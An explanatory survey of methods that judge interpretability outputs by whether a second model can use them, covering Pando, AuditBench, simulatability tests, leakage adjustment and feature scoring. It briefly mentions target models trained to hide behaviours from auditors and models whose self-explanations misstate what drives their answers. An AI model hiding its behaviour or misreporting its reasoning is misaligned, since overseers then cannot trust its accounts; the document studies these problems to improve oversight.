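# Judging interpretability outputs by whether a separate model can act on them

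## What it means for one model to act on an explanation of another

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A large network holds billions of learned numbers, and a person cannot understand it by reading them one by one. Researchers therefore build tools that describe the network's workings in a readable form, such as a ranking of the input words that mattered most, a diagram of the components involved in a calculation, or a paragraph of English. Finding out which of these tools work has proved difficult because, as Molnar explains in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, real data come with no correct explanation to compare against, and only simulated data offer anything close.

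One way to judge an explanation of a model is to test whether a second model can use it. The researcher gives the interpretability tool's output to the second model, usually a large language model, and checks whether it performs better on a task about the first model than it does without that output.

### The parts of the test

The *target model* is the network under study. An *interpretability output* is anything a tool produces about that network, from a list of scores to a written description. The *consumer model* receives the output and attempts a scored *task*. The *baseline* is the same consumer's score on that task without the output, and *uplift* is the improvement over that baseline.

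*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these parts in one design. The targets are copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, further trained to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a particular car. Ten fields describe each car (brand, price, condition and so on), and the researchers planted a hidden rule that uses one to four of them. The consumer is a pair of OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 reads ten cars with the target's answers and writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 more cars. The score is the share of those 90 on which the prediction matches the target's answer, whether or not that answer is sensible. For the baseline, the same pair sees the same ten cars and nothing else.

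Other tests use this setup with a different task. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and can call tools. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, must question a target and name the behaviour that the researchers trained the target to hide. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows the consumer a conversation and asks for the probability that a given edit to the prompt would change what the target did.

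### What the consumer gets to read

The consumer takes text as input, so every output must first be converted to text. One car in *Pando* shows how much the resulting texts differ. It is a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259. The target answers yes, and the planted rule is to buy any used car.

*Gradient-based importance scores* measure how strongly a small change to each word of the input would push the target between yes and no. The tool adds up the scores of the words in each field and gives the consumer a ranked list of fields. For the BMW, a variant called relevance patching scores condition at 7.85, price at 6.82 and year at 4.80, down to colour at 0.91. Condition, the field that determines the answer, ranks first by a small margin.

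The *logit lens* converts a language model's activations into candidate words. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers inside it at one layer and one position in the text. The logit lens takes the step that the model normally applies only after the last layer and applies it to activations from earlier layers. The consumer gets a list of words for each layer. For the BMW, the first layer yields mostly punctuation, and by layer 12 the leading word is "yes". A reader can see roughly at which layer the answer settled but can learn very little about why.

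A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Each feature usually has a short label written in advance by a language model, and the consumer reads the labels and strengths of the most active features. Some labels for the BMW have no obvious connection to cars, such as "code structure and related programming concepts". Zhong and colleagues filtered the features by keyword and found relevant ones, including several about BMWs and about the condition of goods. However, they point out that a feature may be active because the text mentions a car's condition or because the condition matters to the decision, and the label is the same in both cases.

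A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular computation. On paper it is a diagram, but the consumer gets it as a list of nodes and arrows. Each node has a word position, a label and a strength, and each arrow has a weight that shows whether one node promotes or suppresses the next. These lists are so long that Zhong and colleagues cut them to about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit what GPT-5.1 can read at once.

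An *activation oracle* is a language model that its makers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with placeholder symbols followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder they add the target's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after rescaling it to the same length:

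*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary English. In one demonstration, the target plays a game in which it hints at a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and the oracle names the word from the target's activations. Although such answers are easy to read, they are hard to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone, as any reader of it could. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of oracles for the Qwen3 models in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A related tool, the natural-language autoencoder, writes a free description of an activation instead of answering a question.

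All of these outputs are processed before they reach the consumer. For their SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues run the target on 50 generic prompts, take the top 50 features at each position, and use another language model to discard positions where the features share no theme. Karvonen and colleagues let the consumer choose up to 32 positions at a time and show it the top 15 features at each. An uplift figure for "SAEs" therefore reflects both the SAEs and the particular way their output was prepared.

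### Uplift, and what has to stay the same

The quantity itself is a subtraction:

uplift = score(consumer, task, output) − score(consumer, task)

The measure is how much the output raises the consumer model's score, which is negative when the output misleads the consumer. The raw score is not a good substitute, because a capable consumer often does well without help. Karvonen and colleagues give the less obvious reason, for their own test, that some behaviours may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows the best attainable score. A score of 70% could be poor or close to perfect, but the difference between two scores still allows a comparison of tools.

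Subtracting the baseline score from the score with the tool's output isolates the output's effect only if nothing else differs between the two conditions. Zhong and colleagues give every consumer the same prompt, with a slot for the tool's output that stays empty in the baseline. Sheshadri and colleagues let their agent generate 25,000 tokens and then make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, whichever tool it has, and they repeat each investigation 16 times to average out luck. Karvonen and colleagues cap the number of tool calls at five per question. These limits matter because a consumer that can reason longer or question the target more often may improve for that reason alone. Zhong and colleagues call one version of this problem the elicitation confounder. If plain questioning of the target would have revealed the answer, an apparent gain from looking inside it may come from better questioning.

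The consumer also has to stay fixed, because uplift depends on both the output and the consumer. Zero uplift may mean that the output holds no information about the task, that the consumer already had the information, or that the consumer could not use it. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the last case. A language model given the full equation of a simple regression model easily predicts the regression's output for a given input, but fails to find the input that would produce a desired output, although the equation is enough to answer both questions. Zhong and colleagues chose a strong model to infer the rule so that a poor result would be less likely to come from the consumer's limitations.

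The consumer still unavoidably sees less text in the baseline, where the slot is empty, than in the test condition, and extra text can change a language model's answers whatever it contains. To control for this, the researcher adds a third condition borrowed from medicine, a placebo that matches a real output in look and length but has no relevant content.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Quality Without Usefulness*. Their target model forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use, and two language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) write short explanations of its forecasts. The same two models then act as consumers and sort each forecast's error into one of four size bands. In the placebo condition, the consumer reads an explanation from a different week. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo. The real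 explanation's uplift is therefore 2.9 points by the simple formula and 2.1 points against the placebo, but none of these differences is statistically significant. The consumers' stated confidence, on a scale of one to five, rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. One weakness of this experiment as a test of explanations in general is that consumers in all three conditions also saw the numerical importance scores that the text put into words, so the text had little to add.

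The best placebo comes from the same pipeline as the real output, because other placebos can be too easy to beat. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, erasing one direction from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, shifted the model's explanation of itself. The effect survived a control that matched only the direction's geometry, but a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of it. That experiment has no consumer model, but the same reasoning applies when there is one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a control that starts even earlier, by running the whole method on a copy of the network with random weights. When the output is software, the placebo can be a rival product. Singh and colleagues gave data-analysis agents a new package of statistical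 models, and their control prompts kept the same wording but named an existing package, in case the agents were responding to the recommendation rather than the models.

### From human readers to model readers

The idea of testing an explanation on its reader predates language models that can read. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels. In *application-grounded* evaluation, users do their actual work with the explanation; Molnar's example is radiologists testing software that marks fractures on X-rays. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people, but gives them a simpler task that lay volunteers can do. One such task is forward simulation, where a person sees an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output. Another is counterfactual simulation, where the person also sees the output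 and has to find a change to the input that would alter it. Later authors often supply the change instead and ask what the model would do. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people and measures a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate where experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question.

A test in which a model reads the explanation does not fit neatly into this scheme. It involves no people, which puts it on the third level, but its tasks come from the second. If the model stands in for a person, someone should show that it behaves like one. Lukassen and colleagues cite evidence that language models match human judgements of explanations on broad qualities but do worse at checking numbers. If the model is itself the intended user, it doesn't need to behave like a person, and the test is closer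 to the first level than to the third.

Agents are increasingly the intended users. Singh and colleagues observe that people now delegate much of data analysis to agents, including choosing statistical models and interpreting their coefficients, while the tools still produce charts for people to read. Testing with agents is also more practical. Experiments on people require time, money and ethical approvals, as Doshi-Velez and Kim noted, and current tests would be too large to run that way. *AuditBench* has 56 target models and 13 sets of tools, which makes 11,648 investigations at 16 runs for each combination.

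Another laboratory can also use the same model reader. *How to train your model organism* (2026), by a separate team, ran the *Pando* procedure with the same two OpenAI models on 80 planted rules, once with the original targets and once with retrained ones. Human volunteers can't be reused this way, because they are no longer new to the task. Repeating a test with the same model still doesn't give exactly the same result, because the consumer's answers vary from run to run. An agent that Zhong and colleagues set to improve their tools found that identical code could score 83.5% on one run and 77.3% on the next in a quick trial with four targets.

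### Useful, plausible and faithful

A high uplift shows that an output is useful to a particular consumer on a particular task, but it doesn't show that the output is true. Most later work relies on a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will be wrong on some inputs. Usefulness is a third property, and an explanation can have any one of the three without the other two.

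Plausible explanations are often useless. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, gave people either placebo explanations or practical advice for solving puzzles. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but only the advice improved scores. The explanations in the electricity study did not detectably improve accuracy on any of the tasks, even though texts from the same procedure had been rated between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence.

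Faithful explanations can make errors harder to catch. In their last experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the forecasting model's inputs with implausibly low consumption for cold weeks and implausibly high consumption for warm ones, then asked the consumers to flag unreliable forecasts. The written explanations accurately described what the forecasting model had done with the bad numbers. The consumers caught 30% of the corrupted cases without the explanations and 15% with them. The explanations seem to have made the forecasts look sound by presenting the calculations in an orderly way.

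Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example of the remaining combination, an explanation that is useful but unfaithful. A system highlights words in a text and presents them as the reasons for the model's answer, but it picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that user performance should not count as evidence of faithfulness.

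Asking the reader to predict the target's own output does not solve the problem. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the reader knows the correct one, it can tell from the punctuation marks that the target chose the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for a check that can refute the explanation, and proposes comparing the predictions that follow from the explanation with what the target does under intervention. For circuits, researchers can measure faithfulness without a reader by disabling the rest of the network. How much a prediction test can refute depends on the cases in it.

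### A false description that helps

Suppose a bank's model approves loans by postcode, but an interpretability tool says it approves them by income. The description is false, but rich people in this city live in the favoured postcodes, so the two rules give the same decision for 90% of applicants. A consumer model has to predict the bank model's decisions for 1,000 applicants. Without the description, it gets 60% right. With it, the consumer applies the income rule and gets 90% right, an uplift of 30 points, but it is wrong about all 100 applicants for whom the rules disagree.

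The true description would have scored 100%, for an uplift of 40 points. In this test, the whole difference between truth and falsehood comes to 10 points, and all of it comes from those 100 people. Let *d* be the share of test cases on which the two rules disagree. A consumer that follows the false description then scores 1 − *d*, and its uplift is 0.4 − *d*. If the consumer's unaided score stays at 60% whatever the mix of applicants, the same false sentence can earn almost any verdict:

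| Share of test cases on which the rules disagree | Uplift from "by income" (false) | Uplift from "by postcode" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +40 points | +40 points |
| 10% | +30 points | +40 points |
| 40% | 0 | +40 points |
| 100% | −60 points | +40 points |

Uplift measures an output on a set of test cases, and rival explanations can score differently only on the cases where their predictions differ. A random sample includes such cases only in proportion to their frequency. In this city, the two rules disagree on one applicant in ten, so the chance that ten randomly drawn applicants include none who separates the rules is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

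A researcher who suspects that the bank's model uses postcode can do better by constructing test cases. They can change an applicant's postcode, keep the income the same, and ask the consumer model to predict the bank's new decision. The prompt edits that Karvonen and colleagues test have this form. But someone has to think of postcode first. The cases that would reveal its effect are well-paid applicants whose postcodes count against them and badly paid applicants whose postcodes help them, and a researcher who believes the model decides by income has no particular reason to look for them.

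## Training or prompting a second model to predict the first

Researchers ran prediction tests on people before they ran them on models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates to predict the decisions of two small neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were wrong on half of the test cases, so a participant who always gave the correct label would score 50%.

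In the forward test, participants studied 16 of the network's decisions and predicted its decisions on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations and predicted its decisions on the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the network's decision and predicted its decision on an edited copy, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one.

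Few of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 points. Explanations that pointed to a similar example raised accuracy on edited copies by 9.5 points. Most estimates had a margin of error of around ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

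Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network had decided as it did. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted whether participants would correctly predict the network's output on the edited copy. On film reviews, a one-point increase in rating was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A composite of several explanations earned some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. These results do not rule out a relationship between ratings and accuracy, but they do not support the simpler practice of asking people which explanations they like.

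### Explanations in training but not in the test

Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model with thousands of cases, which shrinks the margin of error. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) call the target model the teacher and the model that learns to predict it the student. They compare the student to a graduate school applicant who studies past applications and their outcomes to work out what the admissions committee wants. If the committee attached its reasons to each outcome, the applicant should learn to predict its decisions better, and the improvement measures how much the reasons helped.

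With models, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the teacher on a set of inputs and record its outputs. The correct answers play no part.
2. Use an explanation method to highlight the words in each input that mattered to the output.
3. Train one student on the inputs and outputs, and an identical student on the inputs, outputs and highlights.
4. Give both students new inputs without highlights, and count how often each one matches the teacher.

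The value of the explanations is the second student's accuracy minus the first's. This is uplift, except that the student has the explanations only while it is learning.

The student doesn't see highlights during the test, so it has to rely on what it has learned about the teacher. Otherwise, a worthless method could give away the teacher's answers by highlighting the first words of every review the teacher calls positive and the next few words of every review it calls negative. The student could read off the answer from the position of the highlights, much as the users in Jacovi and Goldberg's example could from highlighted punctuation.

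Pruthi and colleagues tried two ways of using the highlights in training. One penalises the student when its attention (the weight it gives each word) departs from the highlighted words. The other gives the student a second task of marking the words that the explanation would highlight. They started with highlights made by people, to check that students could learn from good explanations at all. With 600 film reviews, the attention penalty raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, and the gain shrank as the researchers deleted more of the highlights.

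They then compared seven automatic methods on a teacher built from BERT, a language model from 2018. Each method could highlight 10% of the words. The methods agreed surprisingly little: LIME and the teacher's own attention weights had 15% of their chosen words in common, when random choice would give 10%. Some of the results, as the share of the teacher's labels that the student predicted, were:

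| Source of the highlights | BERT student, attention penalty, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, marking task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| First words or next words (the trick) | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Size of the gradient | 91.6% | 77.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

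The teacher's attention weights ranked best overall, followed by integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Attention also ranked near the top when the student was an LSTM, an older kind of network with no attention mechanism, which suggests that it did well not just because attention highlights suit a student trained through an attention penalty. Rankings agreed moderately across all combinations of student and training method, with an average rank correlation of 0.52.

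Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the trick gains nothing. This is true of most of their students but not the LSTM, which gained 6.3 points from the trick, 4.7 from random words and 7.0 from the teacher's attention. With 8,000 reviews, the gain fell to 0.6 points for the trick and 3.2 for attention. Having words to mark seems to help a student that has little data, even when the words are random, so random highlights are a fairer baseline than no highlights.

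People did not show the same benefit. Thirty crowdworkers each studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the teacher's labels for 20 more. They scored 69% after studying attention highlights, 68% after LIME explanations and 75% after random highlights, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Adjusting for answers that leak

Withholding explanations works only when a student can apply what it learned from one case to another, and many explanations make sense only beside the case they were written for. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied short texts that justify one answer to one question. Such texts often reveal the answer, which they call *label leakage*. They estimated that explanations written by people did so for about 85% of a set of commonsense questions. They don't consider leakage a fault, since a good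 justification will often mention what it justifies, but it inflates uplift.

Their remedy is to separate the leaking cases from the rest. The consumer is T5, a language model from Google, which they train to predict the target's answer while randomly leaving out either the question or the explanation. The same consumer can then predict from both, from the question alone, or from the explanation alone. A case counts as leaking if the consumer gets the target's answer right from the explanation alone. The researchers compute uplift within each group and take the plain average:

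adjusted uplift = ½ × (uplift on leaking cases + uplift on non-leaking cases)

Suppose that 80 out of 100 explanations leak:

| Group | Cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) | +15 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) | −15 points |
| All | 100 | 72 (72%) | 81 (81%) | +9 points |

The raw uplift is 9 points, but the adjusted uplift is (15 − 15) / 2 = 0. The consumer got 12 more cases right where it could have copied the answer from the explanation, and three fewer right where it could not.

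The two measures also ranked explanations differently on real data. On the commonsense questions, the consumer correctly predicted 92% of one model's answers from that model's explanations, but their adjusted score was −1.3 points. With explanations written by people, it predicted 90% correctly, and the adjusted score was +14.7 points.

Pruthi and colleagues point out a drawback of the equal weighting. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, that one case determines half of the score. A model that merely restated its answers would then score well. If the consumer is right 75% of the time unaided, uplift is 25 points on the leaking cases and perhaps zero on the remaining one, for an adjusted score of 12.5.

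The non-leaking group also includes explanations that point to the wrong answer. One question in the data asks when people buy more products. The correct answer is "economic boom", but the human-written explanation is "being able to use", which is one of the other options. This explanation counts as non-leaking, and it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

Three of the researchers took T5's place as the consumer on 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage matched T5's fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their case-by-case uplift matched less closely (0.29). Crowdworkers separately rated the quality of explanations. Their ratings did not track adjusted uplift, and leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. Hase and colleagues also tried training models to write explanations that score well, mostly without a significant gain.

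### An agent in place of a human subject

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) directly tested whether a model that uses explanations ranks them as people would, which neither of these designs shows. Their method, SimEvals, trains a small machine-learning model on the information a user-study participant would see. The model learns the correct response from labelled examples, and its accuracy on new ones shows how much the information helps with the task.

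They tried three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, and the second was to say whether the output would rise if a given input feature rose. The third was to detect a fault in the model's training data, where the average age replaced the real age for a tenth of the people earning over $50,000. They recruited 80 crowdworkers for each of the second and third tasks, with 20 for each kind of information. For the first, they used Hase and Bansal's results.

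| Task | Information | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| | No explanation | 82% | 71% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 57% | 41% |
| | No explanation | 58% | 49% |
| Is there a data fault? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67% | 41% |

SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input's features, was useless for the second task but the best explanation for the third. LIME did well on the second and poorly on the third. The agents and the people agreed on both reversals, which is good evidence that usefulness depends on the task.

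The agent and the people agreed only on large gaps, not on the level of accuracy. Where the agent detected every fault, people detected two thirds. The match on the first task is also weaker than it looks, because the borrowed human figures combine the forward and counterfactual tests. In the forward test, people answered without the explanations, which the agent could see.

Chen and colleagues therefore offer SimEvals as a way to choose explanations for a user study, not as a replacement for one. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), also describes replacing people as not yet realistic, partly because the agents lack people's cognitive biases. The lack of these biases matters less when the explanations are intended for a model. But an agent trained on hundreds of labelled explanations still differs from a language model given an explanation for the first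 time in its prompt.

Researchers still train agents for this purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations by the accuracy of an agent trained with them minus that of an agent trained without them. Its agents also see the explanations during the test, on the grounds that highlighted input words add no information to the input. But the choice of which words to highlight can encode the answer, as the trick of highlighting first words or next words shows.

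### Asking about a different input

Another way to keep the answer out of the explanation is to ask about an input other than the one being explained. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind SimEvals, applied this to language models' free-form explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. That answer would be wrong but consistent with the explanation.

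The test starts with a question, the target's answer and its explanation for that answer. Another language model writes related questions. Readers judge what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one, and the researchers discard the questions for which it implies none. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the target gives the implied answer. *Generality* measures how varied those questions are, since an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question is of little use.

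In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84%, while those of the older GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 77%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between raters).

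The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 could do the readers' job. On the yes-or-no questions, it agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with one another (0.49 versus 0.50, where zero is chance), though both figures are moderate. This result helped justify prompting a language model to act as the reader without training it on the task.

However, precision has no baseline. A reader who knows that the target is usually right could predict many of its answers without any explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, later used the same set of original questions and added a baseline by having each reader predict first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two phases to compare models' own rationales with importance scores put into words.

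Hong and Roth found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a target model's answers to altered questions, but the benefit varied with the reader and the type of alteration. The weaker of two model readers gained about 31 points on average and the stronger one about 15. The stronger reader had less to gain on questions with added background facts, because it predicted 63% of the target's answers to them without an explanation, against 41% for the weaker one.

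### How much current models' explanations help

The largest test of this kind is in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and explain their answers.

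The researchers built the altered questions from seven existing datasets rather than asking a language model to invent them. For six of the datasets, they paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features. For example, two patients might match except for their age and type of chest pain. Using real records avoids impossible patients, and allowing two differences tests combinations of changes as well as single ones. The seventh dataset, which consists of moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, needed a separate method.

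Five smaller models acted as consumers. Each saw the original question, the target's answer and the altered question, and predicted the target's new answer with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues divide the uplift by the largest uplift possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the consumers' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the explanations removed about 35% of the consumers' errors (the normalised gain). Every target's explanations helped on average, with normalised gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for a mid-sized Gemma.

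The averages hide large differences between datasets. The gain was 43% on diabetes records and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made the predictions worse. One Gemma model's gain there was −30%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five consumers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the target. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. The definition doesn't require that any consumer was right before reading the explanation, so the figure includes some cases that were already hard to predict.

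A consumer might also improve because any sensible discussion of the question helps it, even one that doesn't describe the target. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The targets' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

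Across the five families, explanations from another family delivered between 88 and 95% of the gain from a model's own explanations. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. Most of the gain therefore came from content that another capable model could supply without access to the target. Some of that content may still be true of the target, since two models that weigh a patient's symptoms in the same way will give similar reasons. But the gain alone is weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasoning.

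Stronger consumers again gained less. Qwen3-32B went from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalising, with gains of 34% and 23%. None of the five consumers was among the best models available at the time, so a current frontier model might gain even less. The finding is also specific to two-way choices about short, structured cases. On open-ended prompts, Karvonen and colleagues found no uplift from models' ordinary explanations.

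### Consumers that solve the task themselves

A consumer with knowledge of the subject can often predict the target's answer by answering the question itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this with a prompted version of the teacher and student design in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The consumer reads examples of the target's classifications with explanations, then predicts new classifications without explanations. As in the early tests on people, the target is wrong on half of the cases.

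That balance was meant to keep a consumer from scoring well by just giving the right answer, but it only partly succeeded. On several datasets, a consumer that saw the task description and class names, but no examples or explanations, scored above 70%. Always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%, so the consumer must have reproduced at least 40% of the target's mistakes. It had no information about this particular target, so presumably the two models have trouble with the same cases.

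Explanations added little to this. Three of the four language models that Poché and colleagues tried as consumers showed small gains, and the fourth generally did worse with them. The gains were clearest where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The content of the explanation also mattered less than it should have. In a task of identifying people as dentists, physicians or surgeons from their biographies, one method presented words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" as evidence for "dentist", while another presented words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 71.2% on average. Telling the consumer to imitate the target generally lowered its accuracy.

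One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1" and "Class 2", so that the consumer can't use general knowledge to predict them until it works out what they stand for. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately empty explanation, which gave only the concept behind Class 0, "surgeon", and nothing about how the target recognises surgeons. It still beat every real method they tested. This was another form of leakage, because although the consumer made its predictions without the explanations, it had already learned what the labels meant.

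They recommend including an empty explanation of this kind in every test with hidden class names, so that a method gets credit only for what it adds. They also suggest drawing more of the test cases from the target's mistakes, where knowing the right answer doesn't help.

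## Scoring descriptions of features by whether a model can apply them

Researchers also run prediction tests on single components inside a model. The interpretability output is then a short label, such as "words for positions in American football". The consumer model reads the label and some text, and has to say where in the text the component is active. Researchers call this *auto-interpretability scoring*. They rely on it mainly because an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to check by hand. (Descriptions of a whole activation, in which many features are active at once, need a different test.)

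Researchers can easily get the correct answer by running the target model on the same text and recording the activations. It is harder to decide which text to use and what a good score means.

### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the idea to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion learned numbers. A neuron is one unit in a layer of the network, and its activation is a single number for each token. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which uses GPT-4 in two roles:

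1. Run the target on tens of thousands of text excerpts and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4, as the *explainer*, the excerpts with the highest activations and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron is active on.
3. Give GPT-4, as the *simulator*, the explanation and some text without the activations, and ask how active the neuron would be on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the simulated activations *s* and the real activations *a*:

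*r* = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*aᵢ* − *ā*) / √(Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² · Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)²)

The simulator is the consumer model. A score of 1 means its guesses rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Without an explanation, the simulator would have almost no basis for its guesses and should score about 0, so the score is already close to the uplift from the explanation.

The choice of text can change the score a great deal. Suppose a neuron activates at 10 on "stop" when it follows "don't" and at 0 everywhere else, but its label is "the word 'stop'". In a ten-token excerpt whose only "stop" follows "don't", the simulator predicts every activation correctly and scores 1. If the ten tokens also include "bus stop", the simulator predicts 10 for both occurrences of "stop" and scores 0.67.

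Random text would expose such mistakes, but a neuron is inactive on most of it, so a small sample contains few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which were higher than those on random excerpts alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that SAE features also scored much lower on random excerpts alone, though still higher than the alternatives.

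Most of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". In one layer, the average score on the mixed excerpts was 0.147. When the researchers searched the same layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) whose activations could be predicted from a label, the average rose to 0.718. This suggested that researchers should label directions, such as SAE features, rather than single neurons.

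Bills and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, which puts the simulator's guesses into the network:

ablation score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

*D*(simulated) is how far the target's next-token probabilities move when the simulated activations replace the real ones. *D*(average) is the same measure with the neuron's average activation as the replacement. The test took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

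*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates the same explanations less favourably. It tests whether each neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept in its explanation and on no other text, and whether the neuron carries that concept's influence on the output. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal influence that the explanations implied.

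### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the consumer mainly needs to predict whether it is active at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the simulation with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the consumer reads a label and five short passages and says which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the consumer says whether the feature is active on those words.

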